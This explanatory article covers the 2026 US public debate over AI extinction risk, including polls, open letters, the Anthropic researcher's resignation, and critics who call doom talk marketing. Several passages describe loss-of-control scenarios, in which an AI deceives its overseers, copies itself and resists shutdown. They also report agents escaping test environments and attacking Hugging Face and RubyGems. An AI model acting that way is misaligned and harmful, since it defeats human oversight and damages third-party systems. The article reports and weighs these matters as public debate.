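# Public fear of AI catastrophe and the charge that AI companies lack foresight

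## What the dispute is about and how it reached the public

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. For years, mostly researchers, philosophers and staff at AI companies argued about it. It became a national argument in the United States in September 2026, after employees of Anthropic, a leading AI company, wrote on social media that they believed the technology could kill everyone. Within a week the heads of rival companies had backed a call for slower development, and the US president had called the fear a hoax.

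Many people tell pollsters that AI could threaten human survival, and many think the companies building it are not looking ahead. Their opponents reply that the worried people are the short-sighted ones, because alarm has kept them from seeing either AI's benefits or the facts about it.

### What people fear

"AI catastrophe" is a broader term than existential risk, covering any very large-scale harm from AI, up to and including extinction. If someone used an AI model to engineer an epidemic that killed ten million people, that would be an AI catastrophe, but humanity would survive and recover. People in the dispute often conflate the two. Insiders give estimates of "p(doom)", a person's best guess at the probability of an AI doomsday. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss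 of control over society, so two researchers who both answer "10%" may be predicting different things.

Frontier companies build the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. Most of the fear concerns superintelligence, which they have not yet built. The term means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a public appeal for a ban, says that many leading companies have the stated goal of building it within the coming decade.

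People who worry about such systems generally fear two routes to disaster. One is misuse, in which people use very capable AI to harm others. AI could sharply lower the skill needed to design a biological weapon or launch a cyberattack that cripples a country's infrastructure. The other is loss of control, in which the AI system itself is the danger. It might deceive the people overseeing it, copy itself to other computers and resist attempts to shut it down. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) labels the two routes "humans with superpowers" and "machines with agency".

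Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, is meant to prevent loss of control. It is hard because developers train a model rather than writing out its behaviour, and a model can pass their tests while pursuing something they never wanted. Many researchers expect alignment to get harder if AI systems begin to do the research that produces their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, because each generation could arrive before humans understood the last.

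The distinction matters for judging whether anyone has prepared. A model that does what its user intends offers no protection against a user who intends a massacre, so defences against misuse consist of refusing certain requests, watching for suspicious customers and guarding dangerous materials. None of that helps if the model itself evades oversight. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists the two as separate risks, with economic disruption as another.

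Few people on any side think that today's systems could end the world. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited by Axios, judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and getting access to real-world systems. The dispute is therefore about a forecast, and each side can accuse the other of misreading the future because no event has yet settled the matter.

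### Who is short-sighted?

Lack of foresight can mean failing to anticipate a consequence that one could have seen coming, or anticipating it and failing to prepare. Critics charge the frontier companies mainly with failing to prepare, saying they are building what they cannot control. The companies' chief executives have publicly warned of extinction since 2023, so critics cannot easily accuse them of overlooking the risk and instead object that they went ahead anyway. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* gives the obvious public response to these warnings as "Then why are you racing to build it?" Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first".

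Critics fault the worried public in several ways. Some say frightened people overlook what AI could do for them, or what a country would lose by falling behind in developing it. Others say they mistake guesses for knowledge. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026), the software engineer Jake Gold objects that lay people, including journalists, hear "10%" from a senior safety researcher and assume it is an expert estimate, when nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Harsher critics say the fear is manufactured. David Sacks, an adviser on AI to President Trump, has blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). This charge faults the public for credulity but mainly accuses the people spreading the alarm.

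These charges are compatible. Even if Gold is right that the 10% has no data behind it, the companies may still be unprepared for a danger they themselves assert. A company could also be badly unprepared while much of the public is confused about what might go wrong.

Two other groups don't fit fully on either side. Some critics distrust both the companies and the talk of extinction, which they regard as a way to make products look powerful, raise valuations and encourage rules that would protect the dominant firms. The companies mostly agree that the danger is real and argue that careful developers should keep the lead in developing AI.

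### From open letters to rogue agents

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, was an early step in taking the dispute beyond specialist circles. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Its signatories called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. They also charged developers with a lack of foresight, writing that advanced AI needed careful planning and that "this level of planning and management is not happening". OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of the computing power used for new ones. The signatories answered, "That point is now."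 The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures.

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement that the companies' leaders were willing to sign. The statement, announced in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work underlies modern AI. Leaders from Meta did not. The Center explained in its *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the sentence was meant to open up discussion. It did not commit signatories to any specific action, which probably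 helps explain the breadth of the list. Although he had signed, Amodei still thought in 2026 that a pause had made "little sense" in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the problem from them.

The next large appeal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, went further than a pause. Released on 22 October 2025, it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names signatories as different as the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Hinton. The Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the day of release, and its website later showed 134,015, about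 four times as many as the 2023 letter. Anyone could sign, so the totals are a poor guide to general public opinion. The condition of public buy-in was new, and it made ordinary people's views part of the test for whether the companies should proceed. The 2023 letter had asked mainly for work by developers, outside experts and policymakers.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within roughly a week of each other that some of their models had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems without permission, as the Associated Press recalled in Huamani (2026), *Gambling with our lives*. The models were working as AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI's had coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers store code and models.

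On 28 July, employees of several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures by its organisers' count; Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, gives a slightly higher figure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, were among those who signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They turned to government because each company and each country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

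### September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on the social platform X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

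Huamani reported that the post had reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Fortune (2026) put it at over 150 million views by 10 September. Views are the safer measure, since one person can view a post several times.

Coxon was a junior figure at Anthropic. He told Axios that he had worked there for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He offered this as proof that he had nothing to gain from inflating the company's value, which is a fair point about Anthropic, although he still held equity in OpenAI. In the same interview, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would do next. That is a milder claim than the one in the post, and far fewer people will have read it.

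The reply from inside Anthropic probably alarmed people as much as the resignation did. That same evening, US time, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, wrote that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at "&gt;10% within the next decade", thought Anthropic was trying its best, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", which the British radio station Gaydio included in its report.

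Hinton had already given 10% to 20%, and Amodei had spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". But Hubinger was a serving head of safety research, and he also admitted that his employer had no plan. Axios suggests that the number also shocked people because researchers inside a lab can use 10% to express enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, while people outside hear a failure rate that nobody would accept from an aircraft or a drug.

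Politicians responded within a day. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican and a vocal advocate of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said the technology needed guardrails. In Britain, Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI.

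On Saturday 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer SpaceXAI, backed him the same day, Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Altman wrote that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and Musk said "Dario is right". Hassabis called the direction correct, according to a later chronology in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

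President Trump had already told reporters on 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction, and over the weekend he blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns. On Monday 14 September he went further in six posts on his own network, Truth Social. *I am the hoax buster* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report published by RTL Today, quotes him saying that the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world is a hoax, and comparing it to what he calls the climate and Russia hoaxes. He also attacked Amodei by name. That afternoon, Basu reported, he repeated the message by speakerphone to technology executives and investors in Los Angeles.

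Amodei also faced criticism from the opposite side. On 17 September the technology critic Dave Karpf, who regularly reads tech executives' manifestos, agreed with him that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself, and above all to giving that job to the head of the company that was then winning the race and preparing to go public.

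## The view that AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives

When Coxon resigned, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Worried members of the public, campaigners and commentators broadly share the argument behind that phrase, though few of them set out every step:

1. The people building the most capable AI say that it could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction.
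2. They admit that they have no finished plan for controlling superintelligence.
3. They are racing to build it anyway.
4. The people who would bear the consequences never agreed to the risk.

If all of this is true, a handful of companies are gambling with other people's lives. A critic can make this argument without knowing much about AI, because she can cite the executives' own estimates of the danger. That probably explains much of the argument's appeal.

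### How well the premises hold up

The best-documented part of this charge is that the people building AI believe it is dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects statements from three chief executives. Altman has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to human civilisation. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10% and 25%. A longer quotation from him in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) shows that he was combining the risk from the model itself with the risk from "people, organizations, nation states", so his figure covers human misuse as well as loss of control. It also includes disasters that humanity would survive.

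People inside the companies also admit that nobody has a finished plan. Hubinger admitted this about Anthropic on social media in September. OpenAI made a broader admission on 30 November 2026 in an official post, *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that even if they built perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They want the leading companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how a company would pass the first check.

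Some commentators also point to the summer's rogue agents. The journalist David Futrelle compares the incidents to cockroaches, because anyone who sees one should assume an infestation. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that Meta admitted a break-in too, and that OpenAI later confirmed its agents had also hit RubyGems, a store of code that programmers use across the software industry. OpenAI called what the agents did there "benign", and Futrelle grants that they showed no superhuman intelligence. The incidents are good evidence that companies can lose control of their current systems, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, where critics still depend on a forecast.

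The claim that the companies are "racing anyway" is more contested. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that trying to prevent superintelligence would be harder and riskier than people might expect, because its benefits are so large, building it keeps getting cheaper and more and more developers are working on it. In the November 2026 post, OpenAI still called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". But Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, even though this hurt its competitive position. That counts against the crudest version of the charge, that nothing ever slows a company down, but doesn't refute the charge itself, since a company can pause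 for a while and remain in a race.

The word "anyway" also implies that a company could make everyone safer by stopping. *An International Agreement* describes the companies, so far as they are worried, as stuck in a collective action problem in which each might prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to slow down alone. If so, Anthropic should be judged by how much its own work adds to the danger, not by Amodei's figure of 10% to 25%. If its rivals would carry on without it, its work could add very little to the danger, or could even reduce it. The critic can reply that every company is entitled to the same excuse, so the danger grows and nobody is responsible for it.

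Nobody held a vote, as the claim about consent says, but whether anybody needed to is a moral question that the companies' own words cannot settle. Societies usually leave decisions about new technology to buyers and elected governments rather than asking every citizen to approve it. The critic's best answer is that people can decline to buy a product but cannot opt out of extinction, and that most of those at risk live in countries with no say over American law. OpenAI's leaders conceded something like this in 2023, when, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*, they suggested letting the global public weigh in.

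Polling gives the consent claim some support. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank, asked 1,007 likely voters online whether they agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 82% agreed and 8% disagreed. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when they hear no case against them, so the true margin is probably smaller. In the same survey, voters preferred regulatory guardrails to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. But AIPI described the guardrails as preventing AI from evading human control, which the critics say nobody knows how to do. The respondents seem to have accepted AI development on a condition that the companies cannot yet meet.

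### How people put it themselves

Few people outside the debate make formal arguments about AI. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) recorded 1,087 US adults answering open questions about AI aloud between 23 March and 3 April 2026, then transcribed the answers and sorted them into categories. Asked how they felt about AI, the largest group, 33%, were concerned but had mixed feelings. The most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss, and misinformation and deepfakes. A few respondents said, unprompted, that even the people building AI do not seem to feel in control.

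Interviewers gave respondents more prompting in another question, quoting Musk's statements that AI is an existential risk and a greater danger than nuclear warheads before asking whether they trusted him to manage it. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) reports that a majority did not, and that several respondents pointed out the contradiction of warning about AI while building it. Those answers suggest that some people quickly notice the contradiction once they have heard the warning, but they don't show that people had it in mind beforehand.

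Most respondents could not tell AI companies apart, so they had little to say about particular ones. Those who had opinions talked about ethics, surveillance and profit. They answered months before the rogue-agent disclosures and Coxon's resignation, so people might well answer differently now.

Later in April the polling firm YouGov had an AI interviewer ask 1,184 US adults, in conversations of up to 12 questions, what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. An AI system then sorted the responses into 13 themes. Everyday usefulness came up most, in 63% of interviews, compared with 32% for corporate responsibility and trust and 20% for long-term existential risk. One woman in her late twenties or early thirties wanted the companies kept out of writing the rules because "I do not trust them to make decisions not influenced by profits". An older woman came close to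 the argument about consent when she said she did not want "the likes of Elon Musk and Altman" determining how her government should act or how her life should be, and added, "That's for me to decide".

The 20% figure is less reliable than it appears. YouGov's theme also covered changing power dynamics and the use of AI as a weapon, and YouGov illustrated it with a remark about AI having a bigger impact than the Industrial Revolution. The participants had also opted in to a chat with an AI, and YouGov warns that they are not nationally representative.

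*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that researchers have only begun to study online discussion of AI at scale, and much of the work on these questions is informal. The example closest to the argument against the companies is a small one from LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. In *gabrielrecc's Shortform*, gabrielrecc had the AI model Claude Fable assign one theme to each of 199 *New York Times* reader comments with at least two upvotes. The comments were on a guest essay by Nate Soares, a prominent campaigner against building superintelligence. The theme with the most upvotes, 547 of 4,372, was that money and greed guarantee the race will continue whatever the warnings. The second was agreement with Soares that the world should pause or slow AI.

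However, only eight comments made the point about greed. Sixteen objected that AI doesn't understand or want anything and that talk of doom misleads people, but those drew just 200 upvotes. If gabrielrecc had ranked the themes by number of comments, the sceptics' objection would have come first.

*What does Reddit actually talk about when it discusses AI* (2026), a larger study, found much less discussion of extinction. The analyst searched for 40 terms, such as "AI safety" and "AI replace jobs", and kept 6,374 posts from late January to 1 March 2026. Software grouped posts with similar meanings, the analyst reviewed the groups by hand, and a language model scored the tone of each post. This produced 23 interpretable clusters, the largest containing about a tenth of the posts. The angriest and gloomiest posts concerned job loss, AI-generated spam, AI in schools, the displacement of artists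 and broken trust in particular AI companies. The distrust may only partly support the case against the companies, because the complaints the analyst mentions include ones about GPT-4o, a single OpenAI model, and some may come from disappointed customers.

Videos show a similar pattern. For *Memes > Doom*, the newsletter Free Systems used keyword searches to collect about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026. It had AI models classify the transcripts by stance and topic, and checked some of the results by hand. Videos embracing AI outnumbered those resisting it by about three to one. Among videos resisting AI, creative theft had the largest share of views at 22%, followed by deepfakes and misinformation at 19%. Existential risk had 8%, and many of the most popular videos on it simply show Hinton or another well-known figure giving a warning.

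By contrast, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, used AI models to draw 14 themes from posts in two Reddit communities, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. They chose those communities because members gather there to discuss harm and distress, so the study can show how such people describe their troubles but not how common those troubles are.

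None of this measures public opinion. Commenters select themselves, so nobody knows what population they represent or can estimate the error as a pollster could. A few prolific people can also make a view look common. One reader of gabrielrecc's post cited, from memory, a statistic that about 1% of users write 90% of comments. Search terms affect the results too, because a search for "AI safety" finds people who use that phrase. View counts don't show whether viewers agree with a video. A reader of *Memes &gt; Doom* objected that the three-to-one ratio may reflect what creators have an incentive to produce, because platforms push AI content at people whether or not they want it. *New York Times* readers and TikTok also disagree, which is a good reason not to treat either as representative of the public. These studies are most useful for learning what arguments people make and how they word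 them.

### Distrust of the companies and their leaders

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When asked how much they trusted them, 45% said "none at all" and 29% "not so much", while 21% had some trust and 3% a lot. Two months later, the Pew Research Center asked about leaders of technology companies in general and found that 33% had confidence in them to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for any other group Pew asked about (Ludwig, *Key finding*, 2026).

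The distrust predates the alarm of September. In August 2023, 82% of voters in an AIPI poll said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Candour about the danger does not seem to earn a chief executive much credit either. TechSpot reports that a 2026 poll of young people on trust in technology leaders found 24% for Amodei, who has given some of the starkest warnings, and 26% for Sundar Pichai of Google.

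People's views of the companies' motives are more mixed. In May 2026 CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 adults whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use for each of four purposes:

| Purpose | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% | 22% |
| Replace human workers with AI | 78% | 22% |
| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71% | 29% |
| Make tasks easier for people to do | 68% | 32% |

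Respondents could say yes to every motive they were asked about. Since 78% said the companies want more power for themselves and 71% said they want to advance science and medicine, at least 49% must believe both. Large majorities of both Democrats (83%) and Republicans (75%) thought the companies were after power.

These are fairly recent opinions, and some may be shallow. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a random-dial telephone poll of 1,562 adults in April 2025, asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented respondents' interests. Only 5% said yes and 37% said no, while 54% said they did not know enough to say. Quinnipiac's later poll, 17 months afterwards, does not show that trust collapsed, because it asked a different question, and it is easier to say that one distrusts executives than to judge whose interests they represent.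 Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), published in May 2026, found that around three quarters of Americans either did not know companies such as Anthropic and xAI or had no opinion of them.

Laughlin also compared how much people trusted different institutions to use AI responsibly. The share who trusted each institution minus the share who distrusted it was −14 for AI companies, −18 for large technology companies and −28 for the federal government. Campaigners who want the government to restrain the companies cannot assume that people who distrust the companies will trust the government to do it.

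### Recklessness or lack of foresight?

Distrust can have many causes, so these numbers don't show that most people think AI companies lack foresight. Someone who distrusts Altman or Musk may be thinking of their job, their privacy or Musk's politics. In Laughlin's survey of 1,048 adults, 39% agreed that AI companies' products had been used to spread misinformation and 38% that they threatened jobs, while 20% saw a real risk that they would end human civilisation. Agreement was low for all 32 statements about the companies, so the ranking is probably more informative than the exact percentages, and extinction ranked well below the top complaints.

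Even people who have catastrophe in mind may be accusing AI companies of recklessness rather than a lack of foresight. A company is reckless if it knows of a serious danger and takes an unjustified risk. Both charges can apply to a company that sees a danger and does nothing to prepare, but a company that never noticed the danger isn't reckless in this sense. A company could also prepare as well as anyone could and still be reckless, if the remaining risk was too large to impose on other people.

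The argument at the start of this section mainly accuses AI builders of recklessness, since it begins with their own warnings. A critic can still say that they failed to prepare, but she needs evidence about their preparations, not just evidence of public distrust.

Ordinary people make both accusations. A 41-year-old man from Colorado complained of a lack of foresight, telling Slingshot Strategies, "I don't think any company really thinks of whether they should." A 75-year-old woman from New Jersey described companies that know what safety mechanisms are for but would neglect them anyway. She thought many of the companies were trying to do good, but expected profit to come first, so that "safety mechanisms would be shortcut".

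Polls so far do little to show whether more people accuse the companies of short-sightedness or of recklessness. In Laughlin's survey, 33% agreed that the companies "dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks". That statement fits either accusation, because a company could be dismissing concerns it doesn't believe or downplaying ones it does. The belief that the companies are moving too fast, which 31% shared, also fits both. In the same survey, 31% said that the companies put profit over the public good, and only 13% thought them sincerely interested in limiting harm. Those two answers are closer to a charge of recklessness, since they concern what the companies care about. The 78% in the CBS News poll who think the companies want more power are not obviously accusing them of short-sightedness either, since pursuing power successfully usually requires some foresight.

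A pollster could separate the two accusations by asking whether AI companies understand the dangers of what they are building, and then asking those who say yes whether the companies are doing enough about them. The answers would matter because each accusation calls for a different remedy. Outside experts and tougher tests might help a company that had missed a danger, but they would do much less for one whose chief executive already puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more and carries on. If the critics are right about that company, only a rule that also binds its rivals is likely to stop it.

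## The view that extinction talk is hype that serves the companies

Critics who call AI companies reckless believe the executives' warnings of catastrophe. Other critics distrust the companies just as much but don't believe the warnings. They think the industry has misled the public, with help from journalists.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay for *Prospect*, the science writer Philip Ball argued that the industry had set the terms of the debate. He thinks technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men who build things that most people cannot understand, so that the danger of AI becomes further proof of their genius. Ball objects to this framing more than to any particular probability of doom. He was dismayed that the press so rarely asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. Ball had argued a month earlier, in *Apocalyptic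 AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to take jobs building it, so company staff are not a neutral sample of informed opinion. But they see how the newest models behave before outsiders do, which is relevant to whether anyone can control those models.

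Critics often call this kind of warning "criti-hype", a word Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype" (Richard Seymour, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, Jacobin, 2026). The technology journalist Karl Bode writes in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) that doomsday talk helps companies overstate what their software can do, prepares the ground for protectionist laws, distances executives from their bad choices, and distracts the public from less fantastical horrors.

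These accusations need different evidence, though people often treat them as one. A warning could attract investors without influencing any law. It could also draw news coverage away from other harms even if the person who gave it lost money by doing so.

### Doom as a sales pitch

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, explains how a warning could work as advertising. He says AI companies are spending vast sums on an unproven business model, so they have to convince investors and customers that they are selling the most powerful technology in history. Warning that the technology could end civilization helps them make that case. "If AI can wipe out civilization," he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar stock market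 flotations. The accusation predates Coxon's resignation. Brennan (2026), in *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as ‘clever marketing trick’*, reports that an expert at Trinity College Dublin used that phrase in June about an Anthropic warning.

The accusation could mean that people in the industry warn of extinction to sell AI, or only that their warnings help sell it. For staff, the evidence is mostly against the claim about motive. Coxon left Anthropic shortly before his shares would have vested. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important colleagues who were staying publicly agreed. Bode replies that Coxon spoke up only after making "a small fortune". That makes his sacrifice smaller, but it doesn't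 explain why he would want to inflate the value of a company he was leaving. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and Serazio calls their warnings part of the sell, "intentional or not".

Chief executives' motives are harder to judge, because they gain more from a high valuation and none of them has resigned over the danger. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, from March 2026, quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who saw a mixture of fundraising, self-justification, audience engagement and probably a little ego in their bleak statements. But Axios also allows that the executives may simply be honest, and it describes how the gloom was hurting them. If they meant it as marketing to the general public, it was working badly. Only 26% of voters in an NBC News poll viewed AI positively. Several AI chief executives said privately that they feared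 a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Americans' lack of trust in AI was helping China to innovate faster.

Extinction talk may have worked better on investors and large business customers, as Axios suggests. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion, so Amodei's warnings did not scare investors away. But the investors may have bought in because of what Anthropic's products already did, rather than because of the warnings.

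The companies' paid advertising also fits the theory poorly. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he describes offer help with organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. Companies seem to prefer reassurance when they pay to reach consumers. None of these critics shows that a warning has increased investment or sales, so the claim that warnings benefit the companies remains plausible but untested.

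Ball's essay also makes a stronger claim, that the industry itself imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. His own examples make this hard to accept. He mentions Stephen Hawking's prophecies, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. None of these people was selling AI models. Seymour notes that such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015, when it had no product. The fear helped create some of the companies that critics now accuse of inventing it, although it may have helped them raise money from the start.

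Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. About half said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Another 26% said the leaders make such statements as marketing, so that AI products appear more powerful or important.

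Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concludes that the sceptics "appear to be a loud minority". The poll shows that they are a minority, but not whether they are right, because the public has no special knowledge of what executives believe. Ball could cite the same result as evidence that the industry's story has persuaded people. The poll question, at least as news outlets reported it, presented sincerity and marketing as alternatives, whereas Serazio thinks a warning can be both. The timing was also unusual, because the interviews began the day after Amodei called for a slowdown and were still under way the day President Trump called the danger a hoax.

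People can also believe that the leaders are sincere without trusting them. In a Quinnipiac University poll published later that month, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in AI leaders. If the two polls are comparable, at least about a quarter of Americans distrust these leaders but still think they mean what they say about extinction.

### Rules that favour large firms

A law can favour large companies even if it treats everyone alike. If every AI developer had to spend $50 million a year on safety tests, a company with tens of billions in revenue would hardly notice the cost, but a start-up might close. Public fear could help such a law pass. Axios observes that when executives describe AI as hugely powerful and even dangerous, people are more likely to conclude that very few firms can be trusted with it. Amodei has made a similar argument, that a responsible company should reach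 the most powerful AI before careless rivals do and put strong guardrails on it. In mid-September The Express Tribune carried a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working to create an AI standards body, which could let them write standards that suit themselves.

But the critics disagree about what the companies want. Bode expects a wave of protectionist AI laws in 2027, while the British public policy writer Geoff Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, thinks the companies talk about risk so that governments will not legislate. Mulgan sees the companies as caught in a contradiction. To raise capital, they have to stress how thoroughly AI will transform the world, but the more it will transform the world, the less plausible it is that private companies should guide it. He says they escape by backing interesting initiatives with little impact, such as university ethics centres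 and work on the safety of large models, nearly always as an alternative to legislation. He calls the British government's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park a prime example.

The two accounts can be reconciled if the companies would prefer no law but want a favourable one if a law is coming anyway. That is probably true of most industries. But this explanation can fit almost anything a company does. Anthropic's support for a bill could be explained as a wish for protection from competitors, and its opposition as a wish to escape oversight. A better test would be to work out who would bear the costs of a particular bill. A rule that covered only the most capable models would burden the companies giving the warnings and spare their smaller rivals, while a licence for every developer would tend to do the opposite.

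The proposals that followed the September alarm would affect the AI companies differently. A ban on superintelligence would end a project that the leading companies are pursuing, so it would be strange for them to want one out of self-interest. A slowdown is a less clear case, because it might preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when it began.

Even a rule that helps large firms may be worth having. Clinical trials are expensive, which favours big drug companies, yet few people conclude that untested drugs are safe or that governments should stop requiring trials. A critic who shows that a safety law would entrench OpenAI has found a real drawback, but still has to weigh it against the harm the law would prevent.

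### Distraction from present harms

The complaint that extinction talk distracts from existing harms also predates the alarm of September. When Hinton spoke out about AI in May 2023, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute responded in *No need to wait for the future* (2023) that the danger was already here. The editors of *Nature* agreed in an editorial that year, calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive (*Big bang, low bar*). A committee of Britain's House of Lords later said that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* lists cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation among the near-term risks.

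Critics have quite different harms in mind. Ioan Marc Jones's *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), written for the campaign group Pull The Plug, mentions copyright theft. Bode thinks the neglected story is that America's regulators no longer function.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, which had 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

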